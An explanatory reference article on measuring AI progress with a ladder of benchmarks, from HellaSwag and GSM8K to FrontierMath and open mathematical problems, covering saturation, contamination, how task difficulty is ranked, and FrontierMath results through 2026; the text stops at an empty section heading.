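# Measuring frontier AI progress with a ladder of benchmarks, from basic tasks to research mathematics

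## What a ladder of benchmarks is and what it is for

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators give the tasks to many models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) and compare their scores. A ladder is a set of benchmarks ordered by difficulty, whose results are interpreted together. Each benchmark, or group of equally hard benchmarks, is a rung. The lowest rungs contain tasks that nearly any adult can do, such as picking a sensible end to a sentence, and the highest contain unsolved mathematical problems.

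A ladder uses several benchmarks, though one would be simpler, because models quickly outgrow each one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that a typical benchmark lasts one to three years before the best models all score near the top. Researchers who study language ran into this problem early.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine tests of English comprehension into one score. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the non-expert human score of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and replaced the rest with harder ones that most college-educated English speakers could still do.

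### Floor, ceiling and the ways a score can mislead

The floor of a benchmark is the score expected from random guessing. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) is a sentence-completion test with four possible endings per question. Its floor is therefore 25%, and a score of 27% is almost no evidence of ability.

The ceiling is the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly, and it is rarely 100% because tests contain errors. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, estimated that fewer than 2% of the 8,500 school word problems in GSM8K contain a fatal error, which puts its ceiling at about 98%. Harder tests can have much higher error rates. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics questions.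 A score well above the ceiling is a bad sign, because a model can hardly reach it without reproducing mistakes in the answer key.

Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the ceiling. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, which left about six points of headroom.

Once the headroom is gone, the benchmark is close to saturation, the state in which evaluators can no longer use it to tell the best models apart. If five leading models all score between 96% and 97% on GSM8K, their order is mostly luck. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which models are also hard to separate but bunch at a low score, such as 30%, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The paper also distinguishes saturation from human-level performance, because two models can both beat the average person and still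 differ clearly from each other.

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. For example, OpenAI put all of GSM8K on a public website, so a later model that seems to work out an answer may have been trained on it. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, think many reasoning tests have probably leaked into training data this way, and they include both leaks and real improvement among the causes of saturation. An evaluator cannot distinguish leaks from real improvement by the score alone.

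### Why one test stops working

Even a test that has no errors and that no model has seen will eventually stop distinguishing between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Bad and terrible models both score near the floor, while very good and excellent models both score near the ceiling. Plotted against capability, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The test separates models clearly only in the steep part, and models improve so quickly that they don't stay there long.

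Two mathematics tests in Epoch AI's data show the pattern. In 2023, GSM8K separated models clearly: Falcon-7B scored 7%, LLaMA-65B 54% and GPT-4 92%. The OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American contest for strong high-school students, could not rank models reliably that year. GPT-4 scored 1% and Claude 2 scored 3%, although Epoch AI's estimate from all its benchmarks together puts GPT-4 clearly ahead.

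By the end of 2024, the mock AIME had replaced GSM8K as the test that separated the leading models. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) noted that these models scored above 90% on GSM8K. On the mock AIME, GPT-4o scored 6%, o1-preview 31% and o1 73%. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME and the smaller GPT-5 mini 87%, which left little room to measure further progress.

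Anyone who had only the mock AIME scores would conclude that AI made little progress until mid-2024, made almost all of its progress in the following year, and then stopped improving. All three conclusions would come from the shape of the test's response curve.

### The rungs, from a wet dog to an open problem

The ladder in this reference has seven rungs. They differ in difficulty, and also in what a model has to hand in.

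HellaSwag tests sentence completion. One question describes a woman chasing a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath, and the model must choose which of four events comes next. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The wrong endings stay on topic but make no sense to a person. Zellers and colleagues had a language model write them and kept those that another model misclassified as correct.

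GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person gets. The solution takes a few steps of basic arithmetic (4 × 2 × 12 = 96, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6). Problems in the set take two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

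**Competition problems.** Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones. How many different groups of two marbles can he choose? There are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows, so the answer is 7. The arithmetic is no harder than in Beth's problem, but the solver has to find the approach. The problem comes from MATH, a set of 12,500 contest problems graded from level 1 to level 5, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced. Problems from the AIME, the contest that the mock version imitates, are at level 5.

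**Olympiad proofs.** The first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad, in 1959, asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. The proof is easy by today's standards. Three times the denominator minus twice the numerator is always 1, so the two share no factor greater than 1. Someone has to read the argument to grade it, since there is no final number to compare with a key. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recounts that in 2025 the official olympiad judges graded AI systems' proofs by the same criteria they applied to the human contestants. *MathNet* (2026) collects many more problems from national contests and team selection tests in many countries.

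**FrontierMath Tiers 1–3.** A tier is a level of difficulty or importance within a single benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. One published sample defines a sequence of whole numbers in which each term depends on earlier terms. The solver must find a prime p for which the sequence is continuous in the p-adic sense, where two numbers count as close if a high power of p divides their difference. Here too, a program can check the answer.

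**FrontierMath Tier 4.** The problems in this tier are research-level. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), a lecture by one of the contributors, reproduces a sample problem by the number theorist Ken Ono. The problem defines two functions by an infinite sum and an infinite product, picks out a prime by four conditions, and takes a limit that involves all of these. The answer is an integer of about seventy digits. He says that most mathematicians could not even parse the question.

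**Unsolved problems.** Epoch AI released the pilot of its open-problems benchmark in January 2026. One task was to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, called the Mathieu group M23. Checking a candidate is quick, but nobody had found one that worked. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved in August 2026. This rung is unusual because tasks drop out of it once they are solved.

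Tasks higher on the ladder take people far longer. Finishing the sentence about the dog takes seconds, while FrontierMath problems take specialists hours or days. For the pilot set of open problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page gives the contributors' guesses of how long the best-suited mathematician would have to work full time for an even chance of success. The guesses range from one to four weeks at the low end to three to ten years at the high end, though the contributors warned that they may be no better than noise.

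### Why the spine is mathematics

Epoch AI's *AI in math* page gives the two usual reasons for testing AI on mathematics, even though most people want AI for other things. A program can verify the answers, and the hardest problems reach the frontier of human knowledge. Few other subjects offer both, since essays, for example, have no answer key and spelling has no research frontier. Besiroglu and colleagues add that mathematics demands long chains of exact reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, so a model cannot get by with guessing the intermediate steps.

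The easier answers are to check, the more tasks a rung can hold. One explanation for the size of FrontierMath, which has hundreds of problems, is its rule that each answer must be one exact number. *First Proof*, a project that asks for full proofs, works in batches of ten because experts have to read every submission. But *First Proof* (2026) notes that short answers have a drawback, which is that developers can use problems graded by a program for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes.

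A ladder made only of mathematics tests would still mislead readers about a model's other abilities. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on two indices, one combining mathematics tests and the other software tests. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, below Fable's 167.

Evaluators therefore run other tests as well. Epoch AI (2024) launched its public collection of benchmark results with the hardest level of MATH and with GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It planned to add coding tests. GPQA has since saturated.

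Coding and agent tests, in which a model acts over many steps with tools, also form rough ladders. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions narrow jobs such as fixing bugs, then MirrorCode, where the model must rebuild a large software package from scratch, then the Remote Labor Index, where people compare the model's work on real freelance projects with a human's. Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, is a step beyond these. The order is plausible, but the upper steps are more expensive to run and harder to score than any mathematics test that doesn't require a proof.

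### Four jobs, and the rungs each one needs

People build ladders for different purposes, and a good ladder for one can be a poor one for another.

Ranking frontier models takes only the rungs where those models score in the middle of the range. Testing them on lower rungs is wasted effort, and Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. In late 2026 the useful range in mathematics is narrow, because the best models are close to the maximum score on one hard test and close to zero on the next. The best public models reach about 90% on Tier 4, according to He. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that on a new set of 68 unsolved problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the four other models tested solved none. Someone choosing among small or cheap models has more rungs to use, because many that no longer separate frontier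 models still separate those.

Tracking progress over years also requires the older benchmarks, including saturated ones. Falcon-7B and GPT-5 have no informative test in common, so they have to be compared through intermediate models that took two neighbouring tests. GPT-4 is one such model, but it is a weak link because its scores of 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME are both in ranges where scores change little with ability. The benchmarks need to be close enough in difficulty that some models score in the middle of two at once. Ho and colleagues used this kind of overlap to place around 40 benchmarks and 200 models on a single scale.

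Forecasting needs that same long record, plus benchmarks at the top that are hard enough to leave room for scores to rise. Two estimates from 2021 show how badly a forecast based on a single benchmark can fail. Hendrycks and colleagues tested models that scored between 3% and 7% on MATH. Extending the trend, they calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach 40%. The largest model they tested had fewer than 10¹². Cobbe and colleagues made a similar estimate for GSM8K, 10¹⁶ parameters for a score of 80%. GPT-4 passed 80% on GSM8K 17 months later, and by November 2024 the top models were above 90% on both tests.

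Both papers extrapolated from model size alone and said that better methods would change the outlook, which they did. But the MATH forecast also started from the flat bottom of the response curve, where even rapid progress hardly moves the score. Scores from several rungs would not have predicted the new methods, but they would at least have shown how fast models were improving on tests where the improvement was visible.

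A benchmark meant to warn of an approaching capability has the opposite requirements from one meant to rank models. Every current model should fail it, and guessing should score near zero, because the first real successes would be hard to tell from lucky guesses on a four-choice test. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, for example, has a model play a long strategy game repeatedly to detect when models begin to learn from the repetition. So far they have learned little or nothing. The same article calls for tests of AI research and development as a leading indicator of systems that speed up their own improvement, and says that cybersecurity benchmarks had arguably given warning already.

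## Deciding which tasks are harder

Sentence completion is clearly easier than research mathematics, but tests are harder to rank when they are close in difficulty or require different abilities, as a medical licensing exam and a geometry contest do. Evaluators can rank tasks by at least six criteria, most of which describe how hard a task is for people. Much of the confusion about difficulty comes from assuming that a ranking based on human difficulty also applies to models.

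### Criteria that start from people

The easiest criterion to apply is the level of schooling that a task requires. It needs no data, and everyone understands a label such as "undergraduate". It assumes that schools teach harder things later, but in subjects full of facts this is a poor guide to what a model will find difficult, because the model has been trained on textbooks for every school year.

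Experts can rate single problems, even ones nobody has tried. But they judge by what people find hard, which can mislead them about models. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a blog post from early 2025, gives an example. OpenAI had announced that its o3 model solved 25% of FrontierMath, and Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, expected it to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The post's author then tried o3-mini, a smaller model with similar FrontierMath scores, and knew of no recent IMO problem it could solve.

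Exam boards measure a question's difficulty by trying it on students and recording the share who answer correctly. This is the best evidence of how hard a question is for people, but collecting it is slow and expensive, and the result depends on which students were tested. The method also fails at the top of the ladder, where only a handful of people could attempt a problem.

Human working time has a natural unit and runs from seconds to years, which is why the research group METR built its time horizons on it. Using time to measure difficulty assumes that longer tasks are harder. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Ten easy additions that must all be right take much longer than one addition but need no more mathematical ability. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get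 all ten right only 60% of the time, so the exercise looks hard even though each sum is easy.

### Counting the models that fail

The share of models that fail a task directly measures its difficulty for models, and evaluators often refine this measure with a statistical fit that accounts for each model's strength. However, the resulting order depends on which models they tested and may change with the next generation. Failure rates also cannot rank tasks against each other if every model solves them or if none does.

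A task with a wrong answer key also looks extremely hard, because a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others. Scores then rose across models while their ranking stayed similar, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog. Some of the problems that had seemed hardest presumably contained errors.

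### Rating each demand separately

All of these criteria give a task one number. Zhou and colleagues' own method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), scores it on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post that analyses ADeLe results for 21 models, quotes examples from the spatial reasoning scale. Copying a text without regard to its layout is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5.

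A given level is supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. Zhou and colleagues took this pattern from education statistics and have not yet calibrated it properly.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

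A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Separate scales matter because two tests can be equally hard for a model for different reasons. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% on the easy version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 59% on the science questions of GPQA, so the two tests were about equally hard for it. But GPQA demands less reasoning and more scientific knowledge. A model that reasoned better but knew no more should improve mainly on OlymMATH, which would then look easier than GPQA.

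A score also depends on the mix of questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, preprint) gives an example using questions that mainly demand knowledge of natural science. Llama-3.1-405B averaged 62% on them. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower that average to below 40% but leave the estimate of the model's ability at 4.3.

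The ratings also help predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it missed, a predictor trained on the ratings ranked the correct one higher about 84% of the time. This fell to 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That looks like a misreading of the paper's 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is a score on this pairwise measure for familiar kinds of task.

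No ADeLe question is rated above 5, and the best models now exceed level 5 on every scale, so their ability scores are extrapolated. The scoring also treats each demand separately. A question at level 5 in reasoning and level 2 in everything else counts as much towards the reasoning score as a question at level 5 in everything, even though the second question is surely harder.

### One scale for contest problems

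Contest mathematics is narrow enough for a single number to measure difficulty fairly well. In 2025 Epoch AI combined two sets of expert ratings into one scale. Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for contests, rates contests and parts of contests from 1 to 10. Evan Chen, who coaches the US olympiad team, rates individual problems from the IMO and from the USAMO, the American national olympiad, in steps of 5 up to 50.

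| Rating | Problems | Best results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AIME, problems 1–3 | Above 95% |
| 3 | AIME, problems 4–6 | Above 95% |
| 4 | AIME, problems 7–10 | Above 95% |
| 5 | AIME, problems 11–13 | Above 95% |
| 6 | AIME, problems 14–15 | 69% (GPT-5) |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO, Chen's ratings 5–15 | Above 67% (GPT-5); experimental models solved all three IMO problems |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, Chen's ratings 20–35 | Experimental models solved both IMO problems; xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy solved both USAMO problems |
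| 9 | USAMO and IMO, Chen's ratings 40–50 | No problem solved |

Epoch AI left out rating 1, which covers school word problems, and rating 10, which covers problems too hard even for very hard contests. For the AIME, the scale relies on the organisers to put the problems in order of difficulty. The ratings give only an order, so the step from 5 to 6 may be larger or smaller than the step from 8 to 9.

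The highest ratings have very few problems, with four at rating 6, five at 7, four at 8 and two at 9. A model that could solve half of all problems rated 9 would still fail both problems in a random sample of two about one time in four.

Epoch AI therefore looked for more problems. GPT-5 scored 78% on 15 problems rated 5.5 to 6 from HMMT, a student-run contest. For the top of the scale, Epoch AI gave the public version of Google's Deep Think two problems from the 2024 IMO, ten times each. It never solved either, though one was rated only 8. The public version is weaker than the one that did so well at the 2025 IMO (it scores 61% on that contest, against 83%), but the result is a reason not to call rating 8 solved based on four problems.

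All of this describes the models of 2025. The best models now do so well on FrontierMath Tier 4 that the contest scale is probably most useful for placing smaller models and dating past progress.

### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

GPT-5 scored 69% at rating 6 by succeeding in 11 of 16 attempts, four at each of four problems. It solved every problem at least once. Another model might score about the same by always solving three of the problems and never solving the fourth, which would be beyond its ability.

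GPT-5 shows both kinds of failure on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that it solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in a single attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. More than half of the problems therefore remained unsolved after 32 attempts, and GPT-5 solved many of the others only some of the time. Additional attempts helped less and less, with the second adding 5.4 percentage points and the last 16 together adding 1.5.

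With a single attempt per problem, luck can change how individual problems rank by difficulty. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but it solved only four of them both times. Either run alone would have made two problems that the model could solve look too hard for it.

### How far people and models agree

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of difficulty on real exams. They gave 21 models 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam (each tried out on more than 300 medical students), 793 Cambridge questions on English reading, and 2,723 questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. They then ranked the questions by how well the models did on them.

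A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the models' order and the students' order was 0.13 for the medical questions, 0.30 for SAT reading and writing, 0.31 for the Cambridge questions and 0.39 for SAT mathematics.

These numbers are low partly because the questions were too easy for the models. On 76% of the medical questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, and questions that nearly every model gets right can't be meaningfully ranked by difficulty. Almost all of the disagreement also comes from questions that were hard for students but easy for models. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were easy for at least 90% of the models. On the other exams, the share was between 22% and 32%. Questions from the students' easiest third that most models got wrong made up at most 1.3% of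 cases. So on written exams, models nearly always find a question easy if people do, and may well find it easy even if people don't.

Evaluators cannot rely on a model to predict how hard students will find a question. The models' guesses had an average correlation of 0.28 with students' results, and GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). GPT-4o did much better as a rater for ADeLe, but it had detailed rubrics with examples, and the check compared its ratings with human ratings rather than with students' performance.

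Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used far more models but weaker evidence of what people find hard. They took more than 4,000 models' answers to each of six benchmarks from a public leaderboard and used them to estimate how hard each question was for models. They then compared these estimates with common stand-ins for human difficulty, such as school grade, expert rating, length and number of steps.

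Model difficulty correlated most strongly with answer length in MATH, at 0.56. The number of reasoning steps came next, at 0.49 in GSM8K, but its correlation in MATH was −0.08. Answer length was also inconsistent, with a correlation of −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge. School grade and expert rating had only weak positive correlations with model difficulty in ARC, a set of school science questions. Stand-ins such as answer length may also be poor measures of what people find hard, so these results don't show that difficulty for people is entirely unrelated to difficulty for models.

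Both studies compare questions within a single test, where the range of difficulty is limited. Human criteria work much better across tests that are far apart in difficulty, and are good enough to put them in order. Nobody would expect a model to do well on the mock AIME and badly on GSM8K, for example. But the criteria are unreliable for neighbouring rungs of the ladder and for single questions.

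### Whether training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones

If training on easy tasks made a model better at hard ones, and vice versa, evaluators could infer a good deal about nearby rungs from a score on one rung. Some earlier studies found that training on easy examples worked almost as well for hard questions as training on hard examples, but others found that hard examples were best for questions of every difficulty.

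Kordi and colleagues tested this with finer levels of difficulty. They sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty for models, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every group and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training on one group of questions helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large, some models did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the next few groups but worse from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. On BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest questions made a model worse at the easy ones. The results varied by benchmark and model. On GSM8K, the benefit carried over moderately to other groups for Qwen models and almost not at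 all for Llama models.

These models are small, and the researchers trained them only to imitate given answers, so the result may not hold for frontier models, whose training is much longer and more varied. The result is still a reason to test a model on the lower rungs instead of assuming it would pass.

### When the order reverses

A few kinds of task are easy for people but hard for strong models, and many of them involve vision. Epoch AI researchers laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA furniture kit, then asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%. The researchers had no proper human baseline, but in their informal trials people could do the task in well under half an hour.

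Trick questions are another kind. Some models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby carwash to get the car cleaned, even though walking would leave the car at home. SimpleBench tests this sort of common sense. By May 2026 models had come close to the average human score, though the best ones are still slightly behind according to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*. Epoch AI's article says such questions are getting harder to find. It also mentions a GSM8K problem that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong, though people get it wrong too.

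The form of the answer can also make a seemingly easier task harder for a model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes testing o3-mini on a Hungarian school contest problem, which asks whether a grasshopper can visit every positive whole number exactly once with jump lengths that also include every positive whole number exactly once. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader had solved it. The model failed every time, although in OpenAI's tests it had solved 28% of what were then the hardest FrontierMath problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* attributes this to FrontierMath asking for a number or a similar exact answer, while the contest asks for a proof, and to the surprising difficulty of writing problems with numerical answers that require new ideas.

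It is less certain that FrontierMath's tiers rank problems by difficulty. In 2025, models scored lower on the harder tier, as intended. GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in one attempt, while GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version, solved only 13% of Tier 4. By June 2026 the gap seemed to have closed. Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88% on Tier 4 and about 87% on Tiers 1–3, though the Tiers 1–3 score comes from a secondary leaderboard.

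Even if these second-hand figures are right, they don't show that the tiers are equally hard. Epoch AI scores models on 41 unpublished Tier 4 problems, so a score of 88% would mean 36 correct answers. With so few problems, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so Tier 4 could easily be several points harder. Both scores are also close to the maximum, where a real difference in difficulty would hardly show.

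### How a ranking from July 2025 went wrong

alby13 (2025), in *Frontier AI Evaluation*, a post on a personal blog, sorted the well-known benchmarks into five tiers by the performance of top models as of that month. FrontierMath came first and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, came second. MMLU-Pro came third, on the grounds that the top models scored below 50%. The post names no model for this figure and takes it from earlier material.

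A score below 50% on MMLU-Pro cannot have been right for the top models of July 2025, which were stronger than GPT-4o, released in May 2024. GPT-4o correctly answered 87.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions in the ADeLe collection. *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gives the number of those questions as 5,631, out of about 12,000 in the full test, so GPT-4o got about 4,930 right. To score below 50% on the whole test, it would have had to get fewer than 17% of the remaining questions right, when guessing among ten options already earns 10%.

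If MMLU-Pro is ranked at 87.6% instead, it drops from third place to about eleventh, next to GPQA Diamond, where the post lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 86.4%. The post puts GPQA Diamond in its fourth tier, "The Zone of Saturation".

Other entries have the same problem. The score for a tool-use test comes from Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and the score for a software repair test comes from Claude 4, a model from 2025. The reader cannot tell whether a low score in such a list reflects a hard test or an old model.

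According to Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, but only 1% on the mock AIME, a test of contest mathematics. Comparing the best score of the day on each test would hide this large difference in difficulty, because GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K in 2023 is nearly the same as GPT-5's 91% on the mock AIME in 2025.

### A procedure for ordering tests and checking the order

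1. Draft the order from evidence about people. Use schooling for the lowest rungs, students' results where an exam board has them, and expert ratings and working time higher up.

2. Rate what each test demands, with the ADeLe rubrics or a shorter list that includes reasoning, knowledge, vision, length and the form of the answer. If two neighbouring tests demand different things, put them side by side and not one above the other.

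3. Run the same models on all the tests, with the same tools and the same budget. Include weak models as well as strong ones, so that every test has some that score in the middle. Make several attempts at each task, and record both the average score and the share of tasks that a model solves at least once.

4. Adjust the scores for guessing and for errors in the test. To do this, subtract the floor from the score and divide by the distance between floor and ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, a score of 62.5% on a test with four options and a score of 55% on a test with ten options both become 50%.

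5. Compare neighbouring tests one model at a time, leaving out models that are near the floor or the ceiling on both. Nearly every remaining model should do better on the lower test. If the differences are within the margin of error, treat the two tests as one rung. If many models do better on the higher test, look for wrong answer keys before changing the order.

6. Check the order on models that played no part in setting it. Kordi and colleagues did this with the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. Repeat the check with each new generation of models, because an order that held for the last one may not hold for the next.

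## Making hard mathematics tests with known answers

Contests supply new problems for the middle of the ladder every year, but research mathematics has no annual contest. An evaluator who wants a test at that level has to commission one and trust answers that few people can check. Epoch AI commissioned one such test, FrontierMath. It announced Tiers 1–3 in November 2024 and released Tier 4 in July 2025.

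### Writing problems that a program can grade

More than 60 mathematicians, including professors, olympiad question writers and Fields medallists, contributed to the original 300 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues accepted only new, unpublished problems, so that no model could have seen a solution in training.

Epoch AI wanted the 50 problems of Tier 4 to be pieces of real research. Most contributors were professors and postdocs. Each spent several weeks on a small project in their own field and then compressed the result into one question, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位. Epoch AI also held a two-day symposium where several dozen mathematicians discussed their problems with colleagues from nearby fields.

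Each problem's answer must be something software can compare with a stored solution, such as a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer. The function may run for up to 30 seconds, so the model can have it compute a very long number instead of typing out the digits.

Besiroglu and colleagues wanted the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics to be below 1%. But a 1% chance per attempt gives about a 27% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.99³²). Large numerical answers solve this problem, since a blind guess at an eight-digit number has a 1 in 90 million chance of being right.

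Educated guesses are harder to rule out. A model may compute a few small cases, find a pattern and extrapolate it without working out why it holds. Reviewers look for such shortcuts, but a FrontierMath contributor who commented on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* thought the problems vary greatly in how easy they are to guess. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems, and 量子位 notes that these solutions relied on correct but poorly justified assumptions.

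Other mathematicians then review each problem for mistakes and ambiguity and rate its difficulty. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of the problems private. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, ten problems from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4 are public, which leaves 285 from Tiers 1–3 and 41 from Tier 4 for scoring models.

Keeping the problems secret protects the test from contamination, but it also shuts out readers who might notice a mistake. Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will look closely, though. The first public sample contained a faulty definition that took five minutes to spot, but four months passed before *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reported it.

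### What happens in a run

The model gets one problem, a tool for running Python code and a way to submit its answer. It can use standard mathematical libraries, and each piece of code can run for up to 30 seconds. Epoch AI ends the attempt at 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), counting both input and output. At 660,000 tokens, the model must submit its answer in its next message. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing, so a model that makes one slip at the end of an otherwise correct argument gets the same score as a model that made no progress.

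These settings affect the results. Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 25% with the old budget to 29% with the new one, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The model had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems, so at least one of the four extra points must have come from luck or from working differently under the higher limit.

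Differences between evaluators can be much larger. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, whereas Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power per problem or an easier set of problems (OpenAI tested on 180, Epoch AI on 290). Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users can.

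A bad connection can lower a score. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, three of the 48 problems kept failing for technical reasons, and Epoch marked them as wrong. Without those failures, the published score of 19% could have been as high as 25%.

### From under 2% to saturation

None of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested in November 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest ones for several years. The table gives later results from Epoch AI's reports, including *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The final score is from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

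| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | – | 1 | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | 1 | Epoch AI |
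| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | 2 | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% | 2 | OpenAI |

Astra's 98% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4. It also solved the one remaining problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Fourteen months earlier, the top score had been about 5%, and Epoch AI had warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

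People do poorly on this test. At a 2025 MIT competition, about 40 outstanding undergraduates and experts attempted 23 problems from Tiers 1–3. They averaged 19% and together solved 35% of the problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

The biggest jump in the table, from GPT-5.4 Pro to Claude Fable 5, is the hardest to interpret because Fable 5 was a newer model and Epoch AI had also just repaired the test.

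### How 1 error in 20 became 42%

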